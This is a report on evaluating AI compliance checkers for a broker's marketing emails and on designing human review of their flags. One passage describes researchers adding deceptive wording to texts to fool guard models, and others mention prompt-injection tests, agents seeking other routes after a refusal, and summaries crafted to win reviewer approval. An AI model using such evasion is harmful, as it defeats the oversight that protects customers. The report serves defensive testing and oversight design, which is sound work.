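A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, criteria, reference documents and kind of message that was tested. Paul and Nandy's chatbot became less reliable without any change to its model. The company rebuilt the chatbot's collection of reference documents three times in six weeks without running a new assessment, and the share of invented or unsupported answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Staff also changed the chatbot's instructions three times in eight weeks without a compliance review.

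Paul and Nandy's software compares a digital fingerprint of the documents with the one from the last assessment, and starts a new assessment if they differ. It also checks for changes in the instructions, in the model's added training and in the pattern of its outputs. Smaller changes trigger an automated test within four hours, more serious ones also trigger a manual review within 48 hours, and a newly discovered capability triggers a full reassessment. Paul and Nandy tried the software on only two systems, and judged both against their own reading of the EU AI Act.

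For a compliance checker, the list should also include a new generator. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a judge's calibration can fail even when the prompts stay the same, because a new model writes in a different style or at a different length, which triggers the judge's biases. It recommends checking whether the judge's average error is still zero and, if it isn't, either recalibrating or making no claim about the level of quality.

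The pass mark for a retest should be on record before anyone sees the result. Paul and Nandy propose one for a system's resistance to attacks, and the same formula works for recall:

pass mark = the higher of (minimum level) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

If the broker claims a recall of 95% in its records, tolerates a drop of three points, and never accepts less than 90%, the pass mark is 92%. The broker should write down the reason for each number so that an examiner can challenge it.

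The tester then runs the old and new versions on the same stored emails and looks at every verdict that changed. The new version might catch 12 violations that the old one missed but miss 8 that the old one caught. The net gain of four could easily be due to chance, and if all eight misses concern the same rule, the new version may be worse on a rule that matters. The tester also needs to keep some emails hidden from the builder, because once the builder has adjusted the instructions until the checker passes a familiar set, that set is no longer a valid test.

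When a rule changes, some stored labels become wrong. Before FINRA's new exception takes effect in February 2027, experts have to relabel every stored email that contains a projection. They also have to write examples of new violations, such as a projection sent to investors whom the firm's policies don't cover, because no past examples exist. Until the checker has passed a test on enough of these examples, the broker should have a person review every email that relies on the exception.

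## How accurate checkers have been in tests

Published tests can't tell the broker how often a checker would miss a promise in its own emails, but they give an idea of which models are worth trying and what mistakes to expect. Most of them report F1, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test items are violations. At a base rate of *b*, a program that flags everything scores:

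F1 = 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

If half the items are violations, a program that flags every item without reading it gets an F1 score of 66.7%, so a checker that scores only slightly higher has achieved very little. A lower score is harder to judge, because a checker that flags few items may still be right about most of the ones it flags.

### Financial questions and answers

Dou and colleagues tested their guard model, FinGuard, on FinGuard-Bench, a set of 1,020 Chinese questions and responses about finance. Language models wrote the questions and responses, including some versions without safety training, which are more willing to give unlawful advice. Several Qwen models labelled each text by majority vote, and three financial experts then confirmed or corrected the labels. The table gives F1 scores for selected models. The last row is calculated from the share of violations.

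| Model | Questions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large general model | 78.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 11.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| A program that flags everything | 84.4% | 47.2% |

About 73% of the questions are violations, so a checker that flagged every question would score higher in that column than both general models. The scores for responses are more informative, and also closer to the broker's task, because an AI system wrote the responses. FinGuard scores 21 points higher than GPT-5.1 on responses, although it is far smaller than the largest model in the comparison.

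Qwen3Guard's two rows show the same model under two settings, which differ only in how they treat content the model labels controversial. Switching between them changes its score on responses by 54 points. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which setting each vendor used.

FinGuard had some advantages in this test. Its roughly 496,000 training examples came from the same process as the benchmark and were labelled by the same group of Qwen models. The experts also saw those models' labels before giving their own opinions, which may have influenced them. If FinGuard's precision and recall were equal, it matched the final label on about 91% of responses, compared with the experts' initial agreement of 86.9%. Removing disputed pairs would explain part of the difference. FinGuard may also have learned patterns in the Qwen models' labelling along with the regulations.

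Estimating how FinGuard would perform on live traffic requires guessing the precision and recall behind its F1 of 85.43%. The next table shows three possible combinations and what each would mean if only 1% of responses broke a rule. These figures are illustrative, not test results.

| Precision on the benchmark | Recall | Compliant responses flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
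| 95% | 78% | 1.8% | 30% |
| 85% | 85% | 6.5% | 12% |
| 78% | 95% | 12.2% | 7% |

With equal precision and recall, a broker sending 10,000 messages a day would get about 85 correct flags and 645 false ones. On the same assumption, GPT-5.1's precision would fall to about 4%.

Precision could be higher in live use than in the benchmark, because many of the benchmark's compliant responses answer unlawful questions, and an ordinary email should be easier to clear. Recall could be lower, because about nine in ten of the violating responses follow a question that is itself a violation, which gives the checker a strong hint. The checker gets no such hint when an employee asks for an ordinary marketing email and the generator adds an unlawful promise. Only about 30 of the benchmark's 1,020 pairs are of this kind, with a lawful question and an unlawful response.

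The benchmark also has few examples of violations for each rule. Its 315 violating responses are spread across 35 subcategories, an average of nine each, far fewer than the 59 needed to show that a checker misses at most 5% of violations.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with more than 100,000 items in eight fields. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents. Language models with weak or no safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule, and further prompts turned these into compliant texts on the same topic. Half the items are therefore violations, so a checker that flags everything gets an F1 score of 66.7%.

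On the finance items, the 19 guard models scored from 0% to 90.4%. The best was Granite Guardian 3B, a small model from IBM, which still missed one violation in seven. Three models scored zero, including content filters from Microsoft and OpenAI. They are designed to filter harmful content, so a zero is more a sign that the buyer chose the wrong tool than that the product is poor.

### Rules that are new to the checker

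A checker that works well on one set of rules may do badly on another. To test FinGuard on unfamiliar rules, Dou and colleagues collected ten policy documents from sources outside its training data, and three experts used them to write 100 unlawful questions about consumer rights. FinGuard's F1 was 68.42% before adaptation and 93.62% afterwards, which correspond to 52 and 88 violations caught. The test didn't measure false alarms because every question was a violation.

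The adaptation used self-play, a form of further training that needed the policy documents but no human labels. The model wrote a question meant to be lawful or unlawful, then judged it eight times. Its reward for writing a question was highest when about half of its verdicts were right, which kept the questions difficult. The software discarded questions that the model judged correctly every time or never.

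An increase from 52 to 88 is large enough to be convincing even with 100 questions. But the test contains nothing that the adapted model should have passed, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. FINRA's change in February 2027 mostly permits things that the old rule forbade, so the broker needs to know whether an updated checker stops flagging them, which this test can't measure.

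Gehrmann and colleagues tried an easier kind of adaptation, adding the new categories to the prompt. Their test data is closer to real use than the data in the other tests here. During four red-teaming events, people with backgrounds in finance, security and engineering tried to make financial question-answering systems produce unsafe outputs. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the outputs by majority vote, and two subject experts labelled the rest. Of the 7,340 outputs, 772 were labelled unsafe. The researchers also collected 649 ordinary business questions, written by experts, that no guard model should flag.

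| Guard model | Unsafe outputs caught, standard prompt | Ordinary questions flagged | Unsafe outputs caught, expanded prompt | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 0.2% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 11% | 0.5% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 2% | 0.0% | 25% | 32.8% |

Describing the new categories in the prompt hardly helped three of the four models. The fourth, ShieldGemma, caught more, but it also flagged a third of the ordinary questions, so a reviewer would soon stop reading its flags. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that these models had learned their developers' own categories too firmly for a new prompt to change them.

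The models also did badly on a category they should have handled well, which covers subjects such as violence, weapons and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 has a published F1 of 0.94 on its developer's test set, but it scored 0.34 on this category. ShieldGemma fell from 0.83 to 0.55 and AEGIS from 0.76 to 0.58. The tests' definitions differ slightly, but the researchers don't think this explains most of the drop. A broker should expect a similar fall when it runs a product on its own data instead of the vendor's.

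These results are poor evidence about current products. All four guard models date from 2023 or 2024, before developers began training guard models to read a supplied policy. More than half of the unsafe outputs also involved attempts to override the system's instructions, which is more a security problem than a compliance one. The researchers devised their own categories, including irrelevance and offensive language, which may not break any regulation. One category, covering predictions and targets for the price of an investment, does resemble FINRA's ban on projections.

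### Law, privacy and professional guidance

The legal part of the test by Kang and colleagues draws on guidance from the American Bar Association, several state bars and the UK judiciary. Granite Guardian 3B again had the best score, 80.2%, but missed about a quarter of the violations. The items cover misconduct such as forged documents, fabricated evidence and fraudulent filings. A lawyer has no good reason to do any of these, so the result doesn't show whether a checker could recognise a justified departure from guidance.

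Another of the legal scores shows why recall should never be reported alone. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the violations, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 62.2%. Flagging every text would have given a higher F1, so the model must have flagged most of the compliant texts too.

The models did especially poorly on the EU AI Act. Their best F1 was 67.9%, barely above the 66.7% for flagging everything. On the GDPR, the best was 81.7%. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in *Safety Compliance*, using other models and another set of texts. They split each law into chains of provisions and had DeepSeek-V3.1 write one prohibited and one permitted case for each chain, in the style of a legal dispute. They used half of the 2,696 cases for training and half for testing.

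| Model | Accuracy, EU AI Act | Accuracy, GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance Reasoner, trained by Hu and colleagues | 66.9% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so models' training data probably includes far more discussion of it than of the EU AI Act. Many duties in the AI Act also depend on what a system is for and who provides it, which a short text may not reveal.

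DeepSeek-V3.1 did poorly on cases it had written itself. It may have written "prohibited" cases that contain no clear violation, in which case the labels are wrong and no checker could score well. Or the cases may be sound, and DeepSeek may be better at writing a violation on request than at recognising one. Hu and colleagues asked three doctoral students to rate 50 cases from each law, and the average ratings for fit with the law were above 95%. But one student gave the EU AI Act cases 88%, while the other two gave them 99%. Rating whether a case suits a provision is also easier than deciding the case without knowing the intended answer, which would have tested the labels better.

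Some of the scores for individual chapters are based on too few test cases to mean much. The Compliance Reasoner scored 100% on the GDPR's final chapter, but the percentages reported for that chapter imply that it had only seven test cases.

Stronger general models have done better on a related task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, put 4,435 questions about Chinese and EU law to 24 models. Each question hides a compliance risk, for example behind industry jargon or in a series of harmless-looking steps. The test measures whether a model notices the risk and answers properly, so it doesn't measure verdicts on somebody else's draft. Another language model graded the answers with this formula:

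score = 60% × share of required points covered + 40% × share of forbidden points avoided

Choosing a recent model from a well-known company evidently does not guarantee a good score. GPT 5.5 scored 79.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 72.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32.9%. An answer that mentioned no risk but avoided everything forbidden would score 40%, and ten of the 24 models scored lower.

Three legal experts averaged 72.8%, below the best models, but the two sets of scores may not be comparable. The experts answered only about 90 questions, or 2% of the total, and had no reference material. Their explanations were brief, while the scoring formula rewards answers that cover many points. Researchers graded the experts, whereas a language model graded the models. The experts did better than GPT 5.5 on privacy, scoring 91–93% against 81–84%. Most of their shortfall came from questions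 about social values, where they averaged 60%.

Zhang and colleagues also mention AIReg-Bench, a benchmark for language models that assess whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. That benchmark and the Roche team's test on 120 descriptions of AI systems both involve assessing whole systems, so their scores don't predict how many promises a checker will catch in the broker's emails.

### The order of the questions and the form of the answer

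A model can change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the draft. In *Who judges the judges?*, four small language models that can run on a laptop judged 49 cases. Each case came with four yes-or-no questions about one of five criteria, such as transparency or data privacy. The researcher ran the test three times, with the questions in original, reverse and mixed order. Averaged over the three runs, agreement with the expected answers ranged from 51.5% for mistral:7b to 69.1% for phi4-mini, compared with about 50% for guessing.

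| Model and criterion | Original order | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini, data privacy | 77.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| gemma3:4b, transparency | 80.0% | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| gemma3:4b, data privacy | 47.5% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| mistral:7b, all criteria | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Changing the order of the questions caused drops of up to 25 points. The model phi4-mini looked stable when the researcher reversed the questions and failed only on the mixed order, so a builder who tries only one alternative order may miss the problem. mistral:7b had the same overall score in all three orders but was little better than guessing, so a consistent score doesn't guarantee a good checker. Asking each question in a separate request removes the effect of question order.

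The same study describes three ways in which small models fail as judges:

- **A bias towards "true".** When "true" meant compliant, the models tended to answer "true" even if the text contained a violation. The cause is uncertain, but training models to be agreeable may contribute.
- **A reason that contradicts the answer.** A model would write that the response "does not signal its limitations" and then mark it as compliant.
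- **Sensitivity to the answer format.** When the models had to choose between options A and B, they tended to pick A whatever the text said. Agreement on transparency fell to about 37.5% in an intermediate test of one model, which is worse than guessing.

A "yes" to any of the broker's criteria means a possible violation, so a model that tends to agree should produce false alarms, which a reviewer can correct, rather than missed violations, which nobody sees. Code can catch some of the contradictions between a model's answer and its reason by searching the reason for words such as "fails" or "missing" when the answer is "compliant". The search also wrongly flags phrases like "no unexplained acronyms", which describe a merit. When the search flags a reason, the broker's software could return "cannot tell" and send the draft to a person.

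In tests on prompt injection, where a text contains instructions meant to hijack an AI system, the model qwen3:1.7b matched the expected answers only 37% of the time. The judges mistook descriptions of such an attack for obedience to it. A compliance checker would make the same mistake if it flagged a training slide that shows banned wording under the heading "Never write this".

Adding five worked examples for each criterion raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three of the models. The overall result for qwen3:1.7b hardly changed, because a 44-point gain on prompt injection offset losses on other criteria, including a 30-point loss on human oversight. A builder who adds examples to a prompt therefore has to retest every criterion.

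All of these figures come from a very small test, with nine or ten cases per criterion. The 25-point drop for phi4-mini on privacy amounts to ten answers out of 40. The researcher estimates a margin of error for one criterion of about 15 points if the four answers in a case are independent, and closer to 30 if they aren't. phi4-mini's three-point lead over gemma3:4b could easily be due to chance. Experts have not yet validated the labels.

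The study also reports that a panel that assigns each criterion to the model that judges it best would reach 72.6%, 3.5 points more than phi4-mini alone. The researcher used the same 49 cases to choose the panel and to measure it, which exaggerates the gain. A builder would need to see the comparison repeated on new cases before relying on it.

Text written to deceive the checker can reduce accuracy more than a change of order can. Kang and colleagues took violations that five of the better guard models had all caught and added misleading wording. They falsely claimed that the categories had changed, gave the model a distracting task, or told it what to answer. They then used software to refine the wording based on the models' responses.

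On the finance items, Granite Guardian 5B missed 84% of the altered violations, while WildGuard, a model from the research institute AllenAI, missed 4%. The standard test did not reveal this difference, since the two models had almost the same F1 on the ordinary finance items, 85.0% and 86.5%. A broker's own generator is unlikely to produce text altered in this way by accident, but it may copy some from a customer's email or a website, so a buyer should ask for attack results as well as F1.

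### Weaknesses the tests share

The four larger tests of verdicts differ from the broker's situation in similar ways.

| Test | Who wrote the texts | Where the labels came from | Share of violations | Among the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Language models | Qwen models, then three experts | 31% of responses | GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5 |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | Human testers and the systems they attacked | Human annotators | 11% of outputs | Llama Guard 3 |
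| Kang and colleagues | Language models | The instruction behind each text | 50% | Llama Guard 4 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | The instruction behind each text | 50% | DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Texts that a language model writes on request may be easier to classify than real ones. A model told to break a rule may break it openly, and its violations may share a vocabulary that compliant texts lack. This would explain why simple word-counting programs have done well on other public benchmarks. A buyer can run such a program on any benchmark that a vendor cites. If the program scores nearly as well as the vendor's product, the product's score is not evidence that it applies the rules.

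When test labels come from a model or from the instruction used to generate the text, a checker's score falls if it disagrees with a wrong label and rises if it makes the same mistake. Checkers from the same family as the labelling model benefit most. Having experts review every label reduces the problem, and having them label the texts without seeing the model's answer would reduce it further.

Violations are also far more common in these tests than in live traffic, so a buyer should ask a vendor for recall and the false-positive rate instead of precision or F1. The false-positive rate should come from ordinary business texts as well as difficult ones. Of the four tests, the one by Gehrmann and colleagues has a separate set of ordinary questions for this purpose.

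None of the tests applies Rule 2210 to marketing emails. FinGuard-Bench consists of Chinese texts judged under Chinese regulations. Hu and colleagues use only EU law, and Kang and colleagues take most of their policies from Western institutions and global platforms. Kang and colleagues' finance rules draw on FINRA's 2025 oversight report, among other sources, but focus on fraud, insider trading and money laundering, and a model that recognises money laundering may still miss an unbalanced account of a fund's risks.

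Most of the financial items are also text alone, with no recipient list, prospectus or sending date. The scores therefore don't measure whether checkers can select the right rules or find the right facts.

Most of the models tested are no longer the best available. A current general model would probably score higher than GPT-5.1's 64% on financial responses, although the wide spread in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results is a reason not to assume this. ZeroDrift's comparison covers newer models, but the vendor ran it itself. The broker will get a more dependable figure from the labelled emails it collects for its own test, and it can reuse them when the next model comes out.

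## Giving experts what they need to intervene quickly

A reviewer may have only a few minutes per flag to judge whether the checker is right and decide what to do with the message, so the flag should contain everything she would otherwise have to look up.

### A complete flag for the broker's email

The recipient count, times, page number and confidence in this example are invented.

| Part of the flag | Content |
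|---|---|
| Item | Marketing email to 4,000 retail customers, on hold since 13:05 |
| Passage | "will return 8% a year with no risk of loss" (second paragraph, with the full email alongside) |
| Rule | FINRA Rule 2210(d)(1), binding. (B) bans any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statement or claim". (F) bans projections of performance. (A) and (D) require a fair and balanced account of the risks |
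| Version | The text in force today. The exception for projections that starts on 1 February 2027 would not cover this email |
| Reason | The sentence promises a return and denies any risk. Page 4 of the prospectus warns that the fund's value can fall |
| Missing facts | The checker did not receive the footer, so it cannot tell whether the broker's name appears prominently |
| Confidence | 97% |
| Possible harm | Customers may invest money they can't afford to lose, and nobody can recall the email once it goes out |
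| Suggested correction | Delete the promise and write "The fund's value can fall, and you may get back less than you invest" |
| Time left | Due out at 16:00. If nobody decides by then, the email stays on hold |

The flag quotes the draft rather than summarizing it because a summary can mislead the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to win a reviewer's approval.

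Naming any missing content is especially useful because omissions may be particularly hard to spot. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that the reader has to recognise what is absent.

A flag on an action should describe the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents that work with files. Human review played a part in 105 of them, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on the files. A reviewer can judge "Pays $4,000 to an account this customer has never used" much faster than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval prompts also show whether the user can undo the action.

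### The reviewer's choices

| Choice | When it fits | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The checker is wrong, or guidance allows the departure | Sends this one item and records the reason |
| Edit | A change of wording removes the violation | Selects the rules again and checks the new text |
| Block | The item breaks a rule and has no quick fix | Returns it to the author and remembers the refusal |
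| Ask for facts | The verdict depends on something missing, such as the prospectus | Keeps the item on hold and sends the question to a named person |
| Refer upwards | The rule is unclear, two checkers disagree, or the harm could be large | Passes the item and its history to a lawyer or senior principal |

Some agent platforms already let people do more than approve or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask a person to confirm an action, or hand control back so that the person can change the action's values or add context.

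The software also needs a rule for how many actions each decision covers. Some coding tools distinguish a single approval from permission for a whole session, and the broker's software should treat every release as a single approval. A block may need to cover more than one action, because agents are designed to try another route after a refusal. If the reviewer objects to the purpose of a payment, she should be able to block every payment for that purpose.

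Approving an output should take about as much effort as rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers who had to supply a correction when they rejected a figure were more likely to accept wrong ones. Similarly, if reviewers can release an email with one click but must write a paragraph to block it, they will probably release too many. The software can ask them to choose a short reason from a list in both cases.

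### When nobody answers

If nobody responds to the flag, the marketing email stays on hold, as a suspicious payment would, and the software can alert a deputy once half the remaining time has passed. If the software released messages when time ran out, ignoring a flag would have the same effect as approving the message.

Some messages can't wait, such as a notice that a customer must add money to an account by the end of the day. The broker can have a principal approve a standard notice for these cases in advance, and the software can send that instead of the disputed draft.

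Whether an item is on hold also affects its place in the queue. A violation on hold harms nobody while it waits, but a compliant message may lose its value, so held items should be ranked by deadline and the cost of delay. For items that have already gone out, the harm continues until someone acts. The software should rank those by the harm that a review is likely to prevent per minute:

priority = probability of a violation × remaining harm × chance that the reviewer catches it ÷ minutes needed

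A message with a 20% chance of doing $50,000 of harm therefore comes well before one with a 90% chance of doing $100 of harm.

### The work of 585 flags a day

The checker in the earlier example raised 585 flags a day on 10,000 messages. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes about 29 hours, which requires four full-time reviewers working 7.5 hours a day. Lowering the false-positive rate reduces this workload quickly.

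| False-positive rate | Flags a day | Hours at 3 minutes each | Hours at 4.5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 288 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 140 | 7 | 10 |

Cutting the rate from 5% to 0.5% saves 22 hours a day, the work of about three people, assuming each review takes three minutes. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, the broker would need six reviewers.

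Even at three minutes per flag, four reviewers have almost no time to spare. On a day with 700 flags, they would leave 100 unread by the evening, so a broker whose emails must go out the same day needs extra staff or a better checker.

### Holding everything or only the serious items

Suppose the broker has only one reviewer, who can read 150 flags a day carefully. If the software holds all 585, she has 46 seconds for each. If it holds only the 150 most serious, she can read them carefully, but the other 435 go out unread.

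If the 150 contain 65 of the 90 real violations and she catches 80% of those, she catches 52. To catch as many by reviewing all 585 flags at 46 seconds per flag, she would have to find 58% of the violations. It is uncertain whether she could. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and argues that a guard that requests approval five times can protect better than one that requests it 300 times. Its results come from modelling, not from a study of people.

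Companies that sell AI agents report a similar problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have told the US government that users start approving permission prompts without reading them, and that Microsoft argued for asking people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions.

The broker could also hire more reviewers. The 435 unread flags contain 25 violations. At the earlier figures of $10 a review and $1,000 of harm per violation, reviewing all the flags would cost $4,350 and prevent about $20,000 of harm. If each of those violations did $100 of harm instead, holding only the serious items would save money. The broker can limit holds to serious items only for correspondence, not for retail communications.

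### Experts who accept wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on software. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The broker's reviewer makes an error of commission by rejecting a lawful email because the checker flagged it, and an error of omission by approving an unlawful email because the checker passed it.

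In the study closest to the broker's situation, doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, they missed two thirds of the drafts with errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which summarizes 2025 work by Biro and colleagues. A principal could similarly miss errors in emails that the checker passes, since they may read fluent text quickly and approve it.

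Other experiments planted errors in the advice itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

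People can come to trust a tool more when its early advice is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Similarly, a principal could accept wrong flags from a checker whose first hundred flags were right.

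Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

These differences make it hard to predict how a principal would behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), cardiologists overseeing an AI system usually noticed the facts it had invented, and their assessments contained fewer errors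 overall. The broker can test its own reviewers by adding wrong flags to the queue as well as known violations.

### Ways to keep reviewers alert

A confidence signal can help if it varies with the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the trial can't show which of the two signals helped. The broker could try the same approach by having other models rate each flag.

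The choice of reviewer may matter more than pay. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The participants were crowd workers, so this evidence alone doesn't justify the broker selecting principals by their opinions of AI.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on the fund email should not decide what to do when it is flagged. The paper does not measure the effects of these proposals.

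### Alerts that experts ignore

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct flag. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where software has warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations for decades.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that one hospital's software raised 7,098 drug interaction alerts on 92,272 orders, and doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. Earlier studies spanning 20 years found similar rates. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

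Doctors may have been right to override many of these alerts. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to raise 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the new version more readily.

An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the alerts were correct. About 85% of the broker's 585 flags are false alarms, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss about 85% of them. A reviewer who dismissed 85% at random would have the same override rate but would let through about 76 of the 90 violations. Another expert has to read a sample of the dismissed flags to tell the two reviewers apart.

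Frequent false alarms can make a good reviewer's decisions more like random ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how doctors get into the habit of overriding alerts and so overlook ones that could prevent harm. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

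High override rates are not inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a study from Saudi Arabia, examined a sample of 46,212 medication alerts and found that doctors accepted 71–78% of them, depending on the type of visit. One of the most common alerts was for exceeding the maximum single dose, which is easier to verify than many drug interactions.

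*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists several remedies, including ranking alerts by severity and requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones. Hospitals have shown that each is feasible, but only in single-site studies. The broker could require a written reason to release a message that appears to make a promise to thousands of customers, but only one click to release a message with a minor breach of internal style policy.

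### Explanations and citations

An explanation can help a reviewer find an AI checker's mistake, or make the mistake more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both possibilities with 308 US adults. Participants saw an AI's answer, which was sometimes wrong, before answering each of eight factual questions. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

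| What came with the AI's answer | User accuracy when the AI was right | User accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit against wrong answers. Users opened a source in only 22–28% of cases. Most people get these questions wrong on their own, so a principal who knows Rule 2210 should do much better than these users.

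A link can affect a reader's judgment even if they don't open it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that the presence of citations significantly increased users' trust in an answer. The flag should therefore show the rule's text next to the passage, so that the reviewer can compare them without opening a link.

The form of the explanation matters for experts too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's single best diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI.

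Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in part. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same as the 25–31% when it came with little or no explanation. The rate was much higher with the list, at 63–80%. GPT-4 was also somewhat more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which could account for some of the gain. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage.

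A long list of possible rules might similarly mislead a compliance reviewer into choosing one when none applies. Showing only the rules that the checker flags as broken, with a reason for each, is safer.

Explanations are most likely to help when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, a principal can verify "Page 4 of the prospectus warns that the fund's value can fall" in seconds, but "The email creates an unbalanced impression" gives her nothing specific to verify. The rule-swap tests showed that even a good explanation doesn't prove that the checker used the rule it cites.

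*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they decide before seeing its advice. The broker could show a principal each retail email first, record her decision, and then reveal any flag. She has to read the email anyway, so this adds little time. But Spitzer and colleagues mention research on diagnosis in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones helped little. The broker should test both orders on emails with known violations before choosing one.

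### What compliance staff wanted from BeautyGuard

For *BeautyGuard*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed two legal managers and four IT staff who review proposals for AI products at a multinational beauty company. Five of the six described early review as a bottleneck, because it depended on individual judgment. Four complained that reviews ended in approval or rejection with little advice on how to fix a problem. They wanted graded risks, practical corrections such as a new consent form, and links to the relevant rules and past cases.

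The team built a system in which four AI agents interpret the law, go through a checklist, search for precedents and plan how to reduce the risks. Users can watch each agent's analysis as it appears and interrupt with questions. The final report grades each risk as high, medium or low and puts sources next to the recommendations. If two agents cite incompatible requirements, the system has them recheck the disputed point.

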